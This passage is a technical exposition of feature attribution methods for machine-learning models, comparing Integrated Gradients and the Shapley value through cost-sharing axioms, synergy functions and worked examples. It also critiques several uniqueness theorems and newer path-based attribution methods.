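Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight-line paths because of it. That is a fair defence of using IG, but the theorem still fails because it has to rule out artificial methods as well as natural ones.

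### Why the cost-sharing theorem does not carry over

Friedman's theorem applies to costs that start at zero and never fall when demand rises, and to rules that never give anyone a negative share. Under these restrictions, the rules that satisfy completeness, linearity and the null feature criterion are exactly the averages of *monotone* path methods, whose paths never move a feature away from its final value. But a model's output can fall as a feature increases, as the lender's score does when debts rise, so an attribution method must be able to assign negative scores.

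Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that this freedom allows methods that Friedman's limits exclude. For the model x1x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), any monotone path runs straight along the x1 axis, where the output is always 0, so both features get 0. A path that detours through (0, 1) and (1, 1) gives different scores. On the first leg, x1 is 0, so the output stays at 0. On the second leg, feature 1 rises while x2 is 1 and gets 1. On the last leg, feature 2 falls back to 0 while x1 is 1 and gets −1. The scores (1, −1) satisfy completeness, and the detour method satisfies the other three criteria, but no average of monotone path methods can produce these scores.

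Such a method can even attribute the whole change to the wrong feature. For the model x1x2 − x1 at the same two points, only feature 1 changes and the output falls by 1, but the detour gives feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of −1. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that completeness alone guarantees a non-zero score for the only feature that changes, if the output changes too. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is true of monotone path methods but not of attribution methods in general.

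Two later uniqueness claims had the same flaw, one in a 2020 paper by Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan and the other by Sundararajan and Najmi. Sundararajan and Najmi wrote a model as the difference of two non-decreasing functions and treated each as a cost-sharing problem. This argument works only if the method gives non-negative shares of a non-decreasing cost, which none of their criteria guarantees. For a model with one feature, the rule F(x') − F(x) satisfies the criteria used in this step but gives a negative share whenever the cost rises.

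Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the four original criteria at least restrict the choice to averages over paths that may take detours of limited length.

### Non-decreasing positivity

They fixed this by adding the missing restriction as a separate criterion, *non-decreasing positivity*. It requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value, whatever values the other features take inside the box. The detour method breaks this rule because it gives feature 2 a score of −1, even though x1x2 never falls as x1 moves from 0 to 1 along the axis.

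With the new criterion, the first step of the 2017 argument becomes a theorem. A method for smooth models satisfies completeness, linearity, the null feature criterion and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods. The weights in the average can depend on the input and the baseline but not on the model.

The proof turns any smooth model into a cost function. The model has bounded slopes inside the box, so adding a steep enough linear function makes it non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum. Linearity lets us subtract the linear function's scores, which are the same for every path, leaving the original model's scores as an average over monotone paths.

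This result closely parallels Weber's theorem for games, where completeness and his monotonicity criterion left only the averages over arrival orders. In the two-feature example, both theorems allow the same scores, (4 + t, 7 − t) with t from 0 to 4.

For games, equal treatment then leaves only the Shapley value. For smooth models, it cannot decide between the Shapley value and IG, because both are averages over monotone paths and both preserve symmetry. Any argument for IG over the Shapley value needs something more, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer three options.

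### Three ways to single out IG

The simplest option is to allow only one monotone path for each pair of input and baseline, and to require *affine scale invariance* as well as symmetry. Affine scale invariance requires the scores to stay the same when we change a feature's units or zero point and adjust the model to match. For example, an applicant's scores should not depend on whether the lender records salary in dollars or thousands of dollars, and a weather model's scores should not depend on whether it takes temperatures in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

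Affine scale invariance closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. If every feature differs from its baseline, we can choose units in which all the baseline values are 0 and all the input values are 1. Every pair of features then starts and ends at equal values, so symmetry applies to every pair. If one coordinate were ahead of another on some stretch of the path, we could take a model that multiplies the two features on that stretch and is constant before and after it. The method would give more credit to the feature that lags behind, which would violate symmetry. All the coordinates must therefore move together, so the path is straight, and it stays straight when we change back to the original units. The curved path above violates affine scale invariance. If we record feature 1 in units twice as large, its input value becomes 1, the path straightens, and the scores change from 7 5/9 and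 3 4/9 to those of IG.

This criterion assumes that the units and zero point of each input feature are conventions, which is reasonable for temperatures and money. But the Shapley value also meets this criterion and symmetry. Only the restriction to a single path excludes it, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify that restriction on the grounds that it reduces computation. This is a sound reason to use IG on a large network, but it is irrelevant to whether IG divides the credit better.

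**Proportionality.** The next option considers every method that scores an input against a baseline, not just path methods. Among these, IG is the only one that satisfies linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Proportionality requires that when a model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, each feature's score is proportional to its value. The idea comes from investment. If the return depends only on the total invested, each investor's payout should be proportional to their contribution.

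The Shapley value does not satisfy this criterion. For (x1 + x2)³ at (2, 1), IG divides the output of 27 into 18 and 9, a 2 to 1 ratio, while the Shapley value divides it into 17 and 10.

Proportionality assumes that the inputs are amounts of the same thing, so that adding them makes sense. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks more natural in cost sharing than in machine learning. Combined with affine scale invariance, however, it also applies to every logistic regression, and requires scores proportional to each input's weight times its distance from the baseline. This is because a logistic regression passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a curve, and rescaling each input by its weight turns the weighted sum into a plain one. Analysts already inspect the products of coefficients and feature values in linear models, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, so a lender with a logistic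 scorecard has a practical reason to want such scores.

**Symmetric monotonicity**, the last option, compares *per-unit scores*, meaning a feature's score divided by its distance from the baseline. If model F's slope in the direction of feature i is no greater than model G's slope in the direction of feature j everywhere in the box, then i's per-unit score in F must be no greater than j's per-unit score in G. A feature at its baseline gets a score of 0. This option does not require a restriction to paths or affine scale invariance.

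The criterion derives from another of Young's 1985 results, on incentives for producers. It resembles his strong monotonicity for games, but it compares scores across different features as well as different models. If it compared only the scores of the same feature, the Shapley value would satisfy it.

In the two-feature example, the comparison between features determines how to split the disputed term x1²x2. The term's slope in the direction of feature 2 is x1², the same as the slope of the model x1³/3 in the direction of feature 1. That model depends only on feature 1, so completeness and the null feature criterion give feature 1 its whole output at (2, 1), which is 8/3, or 4/3 per unit. Because the slopes match, feature 2 must also get 4/3 per unit in x1²x2. Feature 2 has moved by one unit, so it gets 4/3 of the term's value of 4, and feature 1 gets the remaining 8/3. Adding the undisputed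 4 for feature 1 and 3 for feature 2 gives 20/3 and 13/3, which are the IG scores, derived here without using a path.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repeat this kind of step for every monomial and then approximate other smooth models with polynomials. They conclude that IG is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, the null feature criterion and symmetric monotonicity. The list for smooth models omits non-decreasing positivity because the other criteria imply it.

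The criterion assumes that slopes are meaningful at every point between the baseline and the input, which is doubtful for a count of past bankruptcies. It also treats the effects of one more unit of salary and one more unit of debt as comparable. Someone who thinks that salary and debt are different kinds of contribution could reject that comparison and keep the Shapley value.

| Methods considered | Criteria that leave only IG | Why the Shapley value drops out |
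|---|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry, affine scale invariance | It averages over many paths |
| All baseline methods | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | It fails proportionality |
| All baseline methods for smooth models | Linearity, completeness, null feature, symmetric monotonicity | It fails symmetric monotonicity |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also derive IG from the way it treats monomials, but they repeat their view that a single best method is unlikely. Economists have shown that no cost-sharing rule has every desirable property, and the same may be true of attribution. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think the less common criteria indicate the contexts in which IG is preferable, and that other contexts may call for properties that exclude it. This position is much more modest than the 2017 claim that the straight path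 is canonical. It also fits the view of Sarpong and Commey, who count the path among the modelling choices that a study should report along with its scores.

### Networks with kinks

Many neural networks are not smooth. A ReLU has a kink at 0, so a network built from ReLUs has kinks where they switch on or off. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that completeness would still hold if the model was continuous and had a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas objected that Cantor's staircase, a function that climbs from 0 to 1, meets both conditions. Its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1.

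They proved completeness under a stronger condition, which ReLU networks satisfy, that the output's rate of change must be bounded. The gradient must also exist at almost every point on the path itself, and sometimes it doesn't. For max(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight path runs along the line x1 = x2, where the function has a crease and no partial derivatives. IG is then undefined, although the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2.

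On either side of the crease, IG gives all the credit to one feature. At (1, 0.9) feature 1 gets the whole output of 1, and at (0.9, 1) feature 2 gets it. Between these points, feature 1's Shapley value falls only from 0.55 to 0.45, and feature 2's rises from 0.45 to 0.55. Lundstrom and colleagues proved more generally that, in networks with ReLU or max functions, there may be no limit to how fast IG's scores change with the input. There is a limit if the model's gradient changes at a bounded rate.

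The uniqueness theorems extend to ReLU networks wherever IG is defined. For symmetric monotonicity, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn either bring back non-decreasing positivity or restate the comparison of slopes in terms of small finite steps. They also replace each ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + e^(αz))/α, a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as α grows. IG's scores for the smoothed network then approach its scores for the original, if almost all of the straight path lies where the original network is locally smooth.

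However, smoothing cannot fill in the missing scores for max(x1, x2). If we write the function as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), the smoothed version gives each feature the desired score of 1/2 for every α. But a network that applies the ReLU twice, x2 + ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2)), computes the same function, and its smoothed version gives 1/3 and 2/3. Scores defined by smoothing would therefore depend on which network computes the function, which implementation invariance rules out.

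### Path methods that give up a criterion

IG's scores for images are often noisy, and researchers keep proposing other ways to accumulate the gradient. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) describes a family of methods that satisfy completeness but change the path or the baseline. The theorems above help identify which criteria each new method doesn't satisfy.

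Some proposals do not satisfy completeness. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) considers versions that weight some parts of the straight path more than others, and shows that the scores then generally do not add up to the change in the model's output. In the two-feature example, a weight of 2t, which is larger towards the end of the path, gives scores of 8 and 5, a total of 13 instead of 11. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) accumulates scores over many paths through a graph, so completeness holds for each path but not for the final scores.

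Changing only the path preserves completeness, linearity and the null feature criterion, as long as the path does not depend on the model. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) does this and claims to keep IG's "full axiomatic guarantees". The claim is true of the 2017 criteria, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's theorem implies that any single path other than the straight one violates symmetry, affine scale invariance or monotonicity.

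Methods whose paths depend on the model fail more of the criteria. An early example is *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which adapts its path to the model's gradients to reduce noise. These methods generally violate linearity, because the path for the average of two models need not be the path for either of them.

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, replace IG's straight path with one that avoids regions where the output changes steeply. They trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. IG gave very different scores to points with nearly the same output, because the straight lines to some of them ran through the steep region between the crescents. In tests on photographs, masking the pixels their method ranked highest lowered the predicted probability more than masking those IG ranked highest.

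They support the method with a new criterion, *No-Cancellation Completeness*, which requires the absolute values of the scores to add up to the absolute change in output. According to their theorem, a path satisfies it if and only if it is a shortest path, when length measures how much the output changes along the way. The linear model x1 − x2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), is a counterexample. Every path gives scores of 2 and −1, whose absolute values total 3, while the output changes by 1. The straight path is a shortest path here, since the output rises steadily along it, but it fails the criterion. An applicant would also expect cancellation if a high salary had raised the lender's score and high debts had lowered it. The experiments may still favour the method, but the criterion does not single it out.

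Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, propose a method for biology, where one gene often controls another. They deliberately give up the null feature criterion so that a feature can get credit for its effect on other features. Suppose that a model reads only x2, and that each unit of x1 is known to raise x2 by 0.8. If the model outputs x2 itself and both features go from 0 to 1, IG gives the whole output to x2. The causal version gives 0.8 to x1 and 0.2 to the part of x2 that x1 does not explain, so the scores still add up to 1. In this version, symmetry holds only for features with the same causes and effects and matching causal mechanisms, and linearity holds only for models that share the same causal graph.

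On simulated data with known causes, the causal method of Michiels and colleagues ranked the root causes almost perfectly. A causal version of the Shapley value came close but took far longer to compute. On data from immune cells stimulated with interferon, their method ranked the responsive regulatory genes higher than IG did, while IG was better at finding the genes whose activity had changed. Michiels and colleagues do not recommend their method for debugging a model, because it can credit a gene that the model never uses.

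## The case that methods differ only in how they share out interaction effects

In the two-feature example, the Shapley value and IG assign 7 of the 11 points in the same way and divide the remaining 4 differently. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think the leading methods all follow this pattern, each sharing out the same list of interaction effects by its own rule. This is right only if the list is the same for every method and the sharing rule determines all the scores.

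### Synergy functions

A dividend is a number calculated for one input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn let the input vary, which turns the dividend of a group S into a function of x:

Φ_S(x) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) F(x_T), summed over all T ⊆ S.

They call this the synergy function of S. For the model 2x1 + 3x2 + x1²x2 with a zero baseline, the synergy functions are 2x1, 3x2 and x1²x2, and their values at (2, 1) are the dividends 4, 3 and 4. The formula also works for models that are neither polynomial nor smooth. For max(x1, x2) with non-negative inputs and a zero baseline, the synergies are x1, x2 and −min(x1, x2). The joint synergy is negative because the two features partly duplicate each other.

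A synergy function that is not zero everywhere is a *pure interaction* of its group S, meaning that it varies with every feature in S and no others, and equals zero whenever any feature in S is at its baseline value. Every model can be written in exactly one way as the constant F(x') plus a sum of pure interactions. The terms are unique because of what happens when the formula for Φ_S is applied to any such sum. A term for a group with a feature outside S is zero at every x_T, because that feature is at its baseline. A term that does not depend on some feature i in S cancels, because it has the same value with and without i, and the two values have opposite signs in the formula. This leaves only the term for S, so the model determines that term.

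### Why the full account is unique

Someone might still define interactions in another way. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's Theorem 1 addresses this for methods of order n, which have a score for every group of features. It states that only one such method meets completeness, the null feature criterion and two further criteria:

- *Linearity of zero-valued functions*: if a group scores 0 in model G, adding G to another model does not change that group's score.
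- *Baseline test for interactions*: if the output stays constant however the features in S vary, while all other features are at their baseline values, then S gets 0.

The proof starts with small groups of features and works up to larger ones. Let F_S be the model that holds every feature outside S at its baseline, so F_S(x) = F(x_S). The difference F − F_S is zero whenever the features outside S are at their baselines, so the baseline test gives S a score of 0 in that difference. By the linearity criterion, S then has the same score in F as in F_S.

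If S is a single feature, F_S depends on that feature alone. The null feature criterion gives 0 to every other group, and completeness gives the feature the whole change in F_S. Suppose the criteria determine the scores of all groups with up to k features, and let S have k + 1. In F_S, every group that is not inside S gets 0, and the smaller groups inside S have known scores. Completeness then requires the score of S to be the total change in F_S minus those known scores. In the two-feature example this is 11 − 4 − 3 = 4. The synergy function meets all four criteria, so it is the method the theorem singles out.

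A critic would dispute the baseline test. A method could give half of the product x1x2 to the pair and a quarter to each feature, and treat every other two-feature synergy the same way. With two features, this method meets the other three criteria, but it fails the baseline test because feature 1 gets a quarter of the product even though x1 has no effect on x1x2 while x2 is at 0. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend the test by interpreting the baseline value as absence, so that features that do nothing while the others are absent have no interaction of their own. They accept that some models may have no baseline that represents absence, and that methods that rely on such a baseline may then be the wrong tool.

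### From criteria to sharing rules

A method of order n can assign each group's synergy to that group. An attribution method scores only single features, so it must distribute each larger group's synergy among individual features. The familiar criteria limit how it may do this.

| Criterion | Limit on the sharing rule |
|---|---|
| Linearity | A model's scores are the sums of the scores for its synergies |
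| Completeness | The parts of a synergy add up to its value |
| Null feature | Only members of the group, or groups inside it, receive a part |
| Baseline test, for a method of order k | A synergy of k or fewer features gives nothing to smaller groups |
| Symmetry | All members receive equal parts, if the method uses only the corners of the box |

Because of linearity, a method's treatment of pure interactions determines its attributions for every model. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call this treatment the method's distribution policy. The Shapley value splits each pure interaction equally among the features involved, as the fairness criteria require of any method that depends only on the game v.

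Game theorists studied such policies long before machine-learning researchers did. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, traces dividends to a 1959 paper by Harsanyi, four years before the one most authors cite. Harsanyi also found that the Shapley value splits each coalition's dividend equally among its members. In the 1970s, Valery Vasil'ev, in Russian, and Hammer, Peled and Sorensen, in a Belgian journal, independently studied the set of all payoffs that dividing the dividends can produce. Derks, Haller and Peters, who at first did not know of Vasil'ev's work, made this set widely known in *The selectope for cooperative games* (2000). Vasil'ev and van der Laan (2001), in *The Harsanyi Set for Cooperative TU-Games*, proved that six axioms single out the set as a whole.

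A rule in the Harsanyi set can be written as a table of non-negative weights that give each member's share of each group's dividend. An arrival order corresponds to a table in which the last member of a group to arrive gets the whole dividend. A weighted Shapley value, which Shapley considered in 1953, gives each player a fixed weight and divides every dividend in proportion to the members' weights. Dehez explains that raising a player's weight can lower the player's score, because the player also takes a larger share of any negative dividend.

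Restrictions on the table give smaller families of rules. One natural restriction is that a player's share of a dividend should not grow when the group gets larger. The earlier rule that matches no distribution over arrival orders violates this restriction, because feature 2's share rises from 0 to 1 when feature 3 joins {1, 2}. Vasil'ev proved that every rule satisfying a stronger version of the restriction matches such a distribution.

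The *core*, game theory's main test of stability, does not narrow the choice in the lender's case. It is the set of divisions that give every group at least what it achieves by itself. If no group of two or more players has a negative dividend, the core and the Harsanyi set are identical. In the two-feature example, both contain every division from (4, 7) to (8, 3), including those given by the Shapley value and IG.

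### Two policies for one term

IG's policy comes from a short calculation. Take a zero baseline and a monomial x^m = x1^m1 · … · xn^mn, and write ||m|| for the sum of the exponents. At the point tx on the straight path, the slope in the direction of feature i is m_i t^(||m||−1) x^m/x_i. Multiplying by x_i and integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives

IG_i = m_i x^m ∫ t^(||m||−1) dt = (m_i/||m||) x^m.

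IG gives each feature a share of the monomial proportional to its exponent, so it divides the disputed 4 into 8/3 and 4/3, while the Shapley value divides it into 2 and 2.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a starker example, x1^100·x2 at the input (2, 2), where the output is 2^101. The Shapley value gives half of this to each feature, while IG gives 100/101 of it to x1. They call the equal split "unsophisticated" and find IG's split much more equitable, since the function multiplies by x1 100 times and by x2 once.

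Their intuition suits questions about small changes, since raising x1 by 1% multiplies the output by about 2.7, while raising x2 by 1% increases it by only 1%. The intuition doesn't suit questions about a feature's absence, because setting either feature to zero makes the output zero.

The exponents also depend on how someone chose to record the data. The volume of a log is proportional to its diameter squared times its length, so IG with a zero baseline gives two thirds of the credit to diameter and one third to length. If the sawmill records cross-sectional area instead of diameter, the model multiplies area by length and IG gives half to each, even though the log and its volume are the same. Affine scale invariance means that IG's scores stay the same when the units or zero point change, but it doesn't cover a nonlinear change like going from diameter to area. The Shapley value gives half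 to each either way, because it uses only each feature's baseline and actual values.

IG also does not divide interactions according to a fixed table of weights. A weighted Shapley value with weights of 2 for x1 and 1 for x2 reproduces IG's division of x1²x2, but x1x2² requires weights of 1 and 2. The difference x1²x2 − x1x2² is a single pure interaction of the two features. Its value at (1, 1) is 0, so every rule in the Harsanyi set gives both features 0, whereas IG gives x1 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and x2 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3.

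Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write completeness as a set of weights that add up to 1 and multiply the synergy's value. This example is an exception, because the synergy's value is 0 at the input and no weight can turn 0 into 1/3. The exception arises because IG shares out monomials, and a synergy can contain several monomials that cancel at the input.

### Whether monomials determine the method

Most models are not polynomials, so a policy for monomials needs some way of reaching other models. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use Taylor series. The approximation T_l of a model F is the sum of all the monomials in its series around the baseline up to total degree l. Their continuity condition requires that, for every model analytic on the box, the scores of T_l approach the scores of F as l grows. (A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals its Taylor series around that point.)

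Their Theorem 3 states that if a linear method meets the continuity condition, its scores for monomials determine all its other scores. Linearity gives the scores for each T_l, and the continuity condition gives the scores for F as the limit of those scores. They conclude that IG is the only linear method that meets the continuity condition and divides monomials in proportion to their exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repeat this result in their 2025 paper as one of the four characterisations of IG.

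The conclusion rests on the false assumption that the series around the baseline converges on the whole box. An analytic function has a series around each point that converges near that point, but the series around the baseline may not converge at the input. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is one of the activation functions they list as analytic. Its denominator is zero at z = iπ and z = −iπ, so its series around 0 converges only within distance π.

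When a model applies the sigmoid to one feature, moving from the baseline 0 to the input 4 changes the output by 0.48, which is IG's score. IG's scores for the Taylor approximations of degree 1, 3, 5 and 7 are 1, −0.33, 1.8 and −1.65, and the swings keep growing at higher degrees. IG therefore fails the continuity condition, as does every other method that satisfies completeness, because completeness alone determines the scores when there is only one feature.

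Any linear method that divides monomials as IG does also gives these scores, so no method meets the stated conditions for all analytic models. Theorem 3 is still true as an implication, but it doesn't apply to IG. Some methods do meet its premises, such as the one that multiplies each feature's distance from the baseline by the gradient at the baseline, which is the same for F and every T_l of degree 1 or higher.

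Smoothing a ReLU network with softplus does not help, because the Taylor series of softplus around 0 converges only within distance π/α. Increasing α makes softplus approximate the ReLU more closely but shrinks this range.

A different continuity condition repairs the result, although neither paper contains this argument. The condition requires that if a sequence of models converges uniformly to F on the box, and their first derivatives converge uniformly to those of F, then their scores converge to the scores of F. IG meets this condition because its score for feature i changes by at most |x_i − x'_i| times the largest change in the slope ∂F/∂x_i.

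Polynomials can approximate every continuously differentiable function in this sense. With one feature, Weierstrass's approximation theorem gives polynomials close to the derivative, and their integrals are close to the function. Bernstein polynomials do the same for several features. Every polynomial is a weighted sum of monomials centred on the baseline, so a linear method that divides monomials as IG does must agree with IG on all polynomials. The new condition extends this agreement to every continuously differentiable model, including the sigmoid.

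The condition has to involve derivatives. The output of the model ε·sin((x1 − x2)/ε) is always within ε of 0. Yet with a zero baseline and the input (1, 1), IG gives the features 1 and −1 however small ε is, because the partial derivatives along the line x1 = x2 are 1 and −1. The Shapley value uses only outputs, so both of its scores tend to 0 as ε does.

The Shapley value also meets the repaired condition, and it divides a monomial equally among its features. On continuously differentiable models, the two methods therefore differ only in whether a feature's share of a monomial depends on the exponents. This strongly supports Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's view.

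Even with this repair, a model cannot always be treated as a fixed set of monomials that a method shares out. No power series around 0 converges to the sigmoid at z = 4. The polynomials that approximate the sigmoid have different coefficients at every stage, and IG's score is the limit of their scores. Synergy functions avoid this problem because every model with a baseline has them.

### Fourteen methods in one system

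In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) extend this approach to methods that fail the usual criteria. They expand a model in a Taylor series around the baseline and, for each group of features, add up the terms that involve every feature in the group and no others. Where the series converges, this sum equals the group's dividend. They write each of the fourteen methods as a rule for allocating the effects of single features and of groups.

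Their example is a model that scores a picture as a study room by 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each object is present (1) or absent (0). With all three present, the Shapley value gives the book 3 + 2/3. Occlusion-1, which scores a feature by the drop in output when that feature is set to its baseline, gives the book 3 + 2. It also gives the desk and the lamp the full 2 each, so it counts the joint effect three times.

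Deng and colleagues propose three principles. A single feature's own effect should go entirely to that feature, a group's effect should go only to its members, and the members' shares should add up to the whole effect. These principles apply completeness and the null feature criterion to one effect at a time. Occlusion-1 violates the third. A variant that blanks out a patch of pixels at a time also gives pixels credit for interactions they aren't part of. The Shapley value and IG satisfy all three, so the principles give no reason to prefer one over the other.

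The term x1²x2 at (2, 1), which is worth 4, shows how far apart the methods can be.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| IG | 8/3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Occlusion-1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Gradient times input | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Some of the fourteen methods fit the system less well than others. Deng and colleagues describe gradient-times-input as allocating only a first-order effect, but that effect belongs to a linear approximation of the network. The function x1²x2 has no first-order part around a zero baseline, yet the method gives 8 to x1 and 4 to x2. In terms of the model's own monomials, the method gives each feature the monomial's value multiplied by the feature's exponent.

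They also give the same formula to IG and to DeepLIFT Rescale, which passes scores backwards through a network layer by layer. But the formula cannot hold in general for DeepLIFT on whole networks, because Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. A rule for sharing out the function's own effects would give both networks the same scores. So the claim that methods differ only in their sharing rules holds for methods that meet linearity, completeness and the null feature criterion and depend only on the function, while other methods also differ in what they share out.

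### Explanation or restatement

A critic could reply that a distribution policy only restates a method. A model is the sum of its pure interactions, so a linear method's scores for those interactions determine its scores for the model. A method that gave each synergy entirely to the member that comes first alphabetically would have the same kind of uniqueness theorem. Shapley's criteria can appeal to someone who has never seen the Shapley value's scores, whereas the requirement to split each synergy equally already specifies those scores.

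Il Idrissi and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the Shapley value itself, finding it unclear what an equal division of dividends means when the players are features of a model. They suggest deriving the weights from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities so as to minimize a cost function, and choosing a cost function that reflects the purpose of the explanation. They say nobody has yet tried this.

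The critic is right that these theorems give no reason to prefer one policy over another. But they are still useful, because they reduce a dispute over whole models to a dispute over one term, where people can judge the answers directly, as with the log. They also show that the choice of method matters little when a model's joint synergies are all small, since every rule with a fixed table of weights then gives nearly the same scores.

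A recent example is ESENSC, a method that takes much less computation than exact Shapley values. *ESENSC* (2026) expresses the gap between its scores and exact SHAP scores in terms of dividends. Pairs contribute nothing to this gap, and only groups of three or more features can. If the dividends of those larger groups, excluding the full set, are small in total, the two methods' scores must be close. A user can check this condition without deciding which method is right.

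### Splitting features into small steps

Aumann and Shapley's idea of treating small parts of a feature as players gives a better reason for IG's policy. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) applies this idea to one group's synergy function at a time. It divides each feature's move from baseline to input into m equal steps. The value of a set of steps is the synergy at the point those steps reach, and a feature's share is the sum of its steps' Shapley values. With m = 1, this is the ordinary equal split. As m grows, each feature's share approaches the share of the synergy that IG gives it, provided the synergy function is continuously differentiable.

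The term x1²x2 shows why the exponents come to matter. After A steps of feature 1 and B steps of feature 2, the term has reached 4A²B/m³. The number A²B counts the ways to pick one of feature 1's steps, then one of feature 1's steps again (possibly the same one), and then one of feature 2's steps. Each selection acts as a unanimity game worth 4/m³, and its steps share that amount equally. In a fraction 1/m of the selections, both picks for feature 1 are the same step, so each feature gets half. In all the others, feature 1 supplies two of the three steps and gets two thirds. Feature 1's part of the term is therefore

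(1/m)(1/2) + (1 − 1/m)(2/3) = 2/3 − 1/(6m).

Feature 1 gets 2 of the disputed 4 when m = 1, 2.6 when m = 10, and 8/3 in the limit. IG therefore applies the equal split to steps. A feature's exponent is the number of its steps in a typical selection. Anyone who accepts symmetry between steps has a reason for IG's policy beyond the policy itself, but must also accept that a small part of a feature can be present by itself.

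Belahcen and Mussard applied the small-step method to counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different result. On a German credit dataset, the method ranked the features differently from the equal split for 17 of 138 low-scoring applicants. For one applicant, having a checking account and clearing a poor credit history had a joint effect of 0.132 on the model's score. The equal split gave each feature 0.066, while the small-step method gave 0.114 to the checking account and 0.018 to the credit history.

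That example also shows a weakness of the method. Both features are coded as 0 or 1, and values in between are impossible. For categorical features, Belahcen and Mussard propose mixing the model's outputs at the two end values instead of running the model on values between them. If both features are treated this way, their synergy grows as the product of their two positions, and each feature gets half of it for every m. The unequal division must therefore come from running the model on impossible intermediate values of at least one feature.

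In a heart disease dataset, they studied a joint effect of 0.0103 from cholesterol and two measurements taken during exercise. The equal split gave cholesterol 0.0034, and small steps gave it −0.0044. They call the positive score a sign error that could misdirect treatment. But the data contain no true division to compare with, and no rule in the Harsanyi set allows a negative part of a positive effect. Their simulated test has the same limitation, because its "ground truth" is IG's own division of x1x2². The limit theorem also does not cover the model in the heart study, an ensemble of decision trees, because its output jumps at thresholds.

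A test with handwritten digits at least uses a measure independent of the two rules. Belahcen and Mussard turned an image of a 1 into a 7 one pixel at a time, in order of the pixels' scores. The classifier's probability for 7 passed 50% after 4 pixels with small steps, 5 with the equal split, and 14 when pixels were ranked by how much they differed between the images. Both rules did far better than this simple ranking and differed only slightly from each other.

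### Hierarchies in which some groups cannot form

Everything so far assumes that any set of players can form a group. *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions* (Forré and Jansma, 2025) drops this assumption. It represents the players and possible groups as nodes in a directed acyclic multigraph, a network of one-way edges that has no cycles and may have several edges between the same two nodes. The players are the nodes with no incoming edges. A node's synergy is its value minus the synergies of all the nodes that lead to it. Synergies can be vectors as well as numbers. Each player gets a share of a node's synergy proportional to the number of paths from the player to the node.

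Suppose features 1 and 2 can form a pair, and so can features 1 and 3, but features 2 and 3 cannot. Feature 1 then has two paths to the full group, one through each pair, while features 2 and 3 have one path each. Feature 1 therefore gets half of the full group's synergy, and features 2 and 3 get a quarter each. If all three pairs can form, every feature has two paths and the split is equal again.

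Forré and Jansma prove that three criteria single out this rule: linearity, weak elements and flat hierarchy. The *weak elements* criterion requires the scores to stay the same when a group with zero synergy is deleted and edges are added to preserve the number of paths. The *flat hierarchy* criterion requires that, in a graph with no intermediate nodes, a node's synergy go to the players in proportion to their edges. Linearity reduces the problem to games in which only one node has synergy. The weak elements criterion then justifies removing every intermediate node, and the flat hierarchy criterion determines how to divide the remaining node's synergy among the players. Completeness, symmetry and a version of the null feature criterion all follow.

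The flat hierarchy criterion is itself a sharing rule, so this theorem is partly open to the objection that it restates its assumptions. The weak elements criterion adds content because it extends the rule from flat graphs to all others. In a flat graph with two edges from feature 1 and one from feature 2, the rule divides a synergy 2 to 1, as IG does for x1²x2. Some earlier extensions of the Shapley value to restricted hierarchies replaced symmetry with a criterion called hierarchical strength, and Forré and Jansma report that these extensions give different scores even in simple examples.

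## Rival criteria for scoring interactions

An interaction method also needs a rule for dividing effects that involve more features than the largest group it scores. For example, with a zero baseline, the model x1²x2x3 outputs 4 × 1 × 3 = 12 at the input (2, 1, 3), and the output falls to 0 if any one feature is reset to its baseline. The entire 12 is therefore a pure interaction of three features, and a method of order 2 has to divide it among three single features and three pairs.

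### What the four criteria leave open

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains how the four basic criteria extend to groups. Linearity, completeness and the null feature criterion carry over directly. Symmetry requires that if features i and j are interchangeable, swapping one for the other in a group leaves the group's score unchanged. These criteria single out the Shapley value for k = 1, but they don't single out one method for larger k.

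In the game that the running example generates, a group that lacks any of the three features achieves 0, so the features are interchangeable. Symmetry therefore gives every single feature the same score a and every pair the same score b. Completeness requires 3a + 3b = 12, so b = 4 − a, and a can be any number. The criteria leave one free number of this kind for every group of two or more features. They don't even require a method to give all of x1x2 to the pair.

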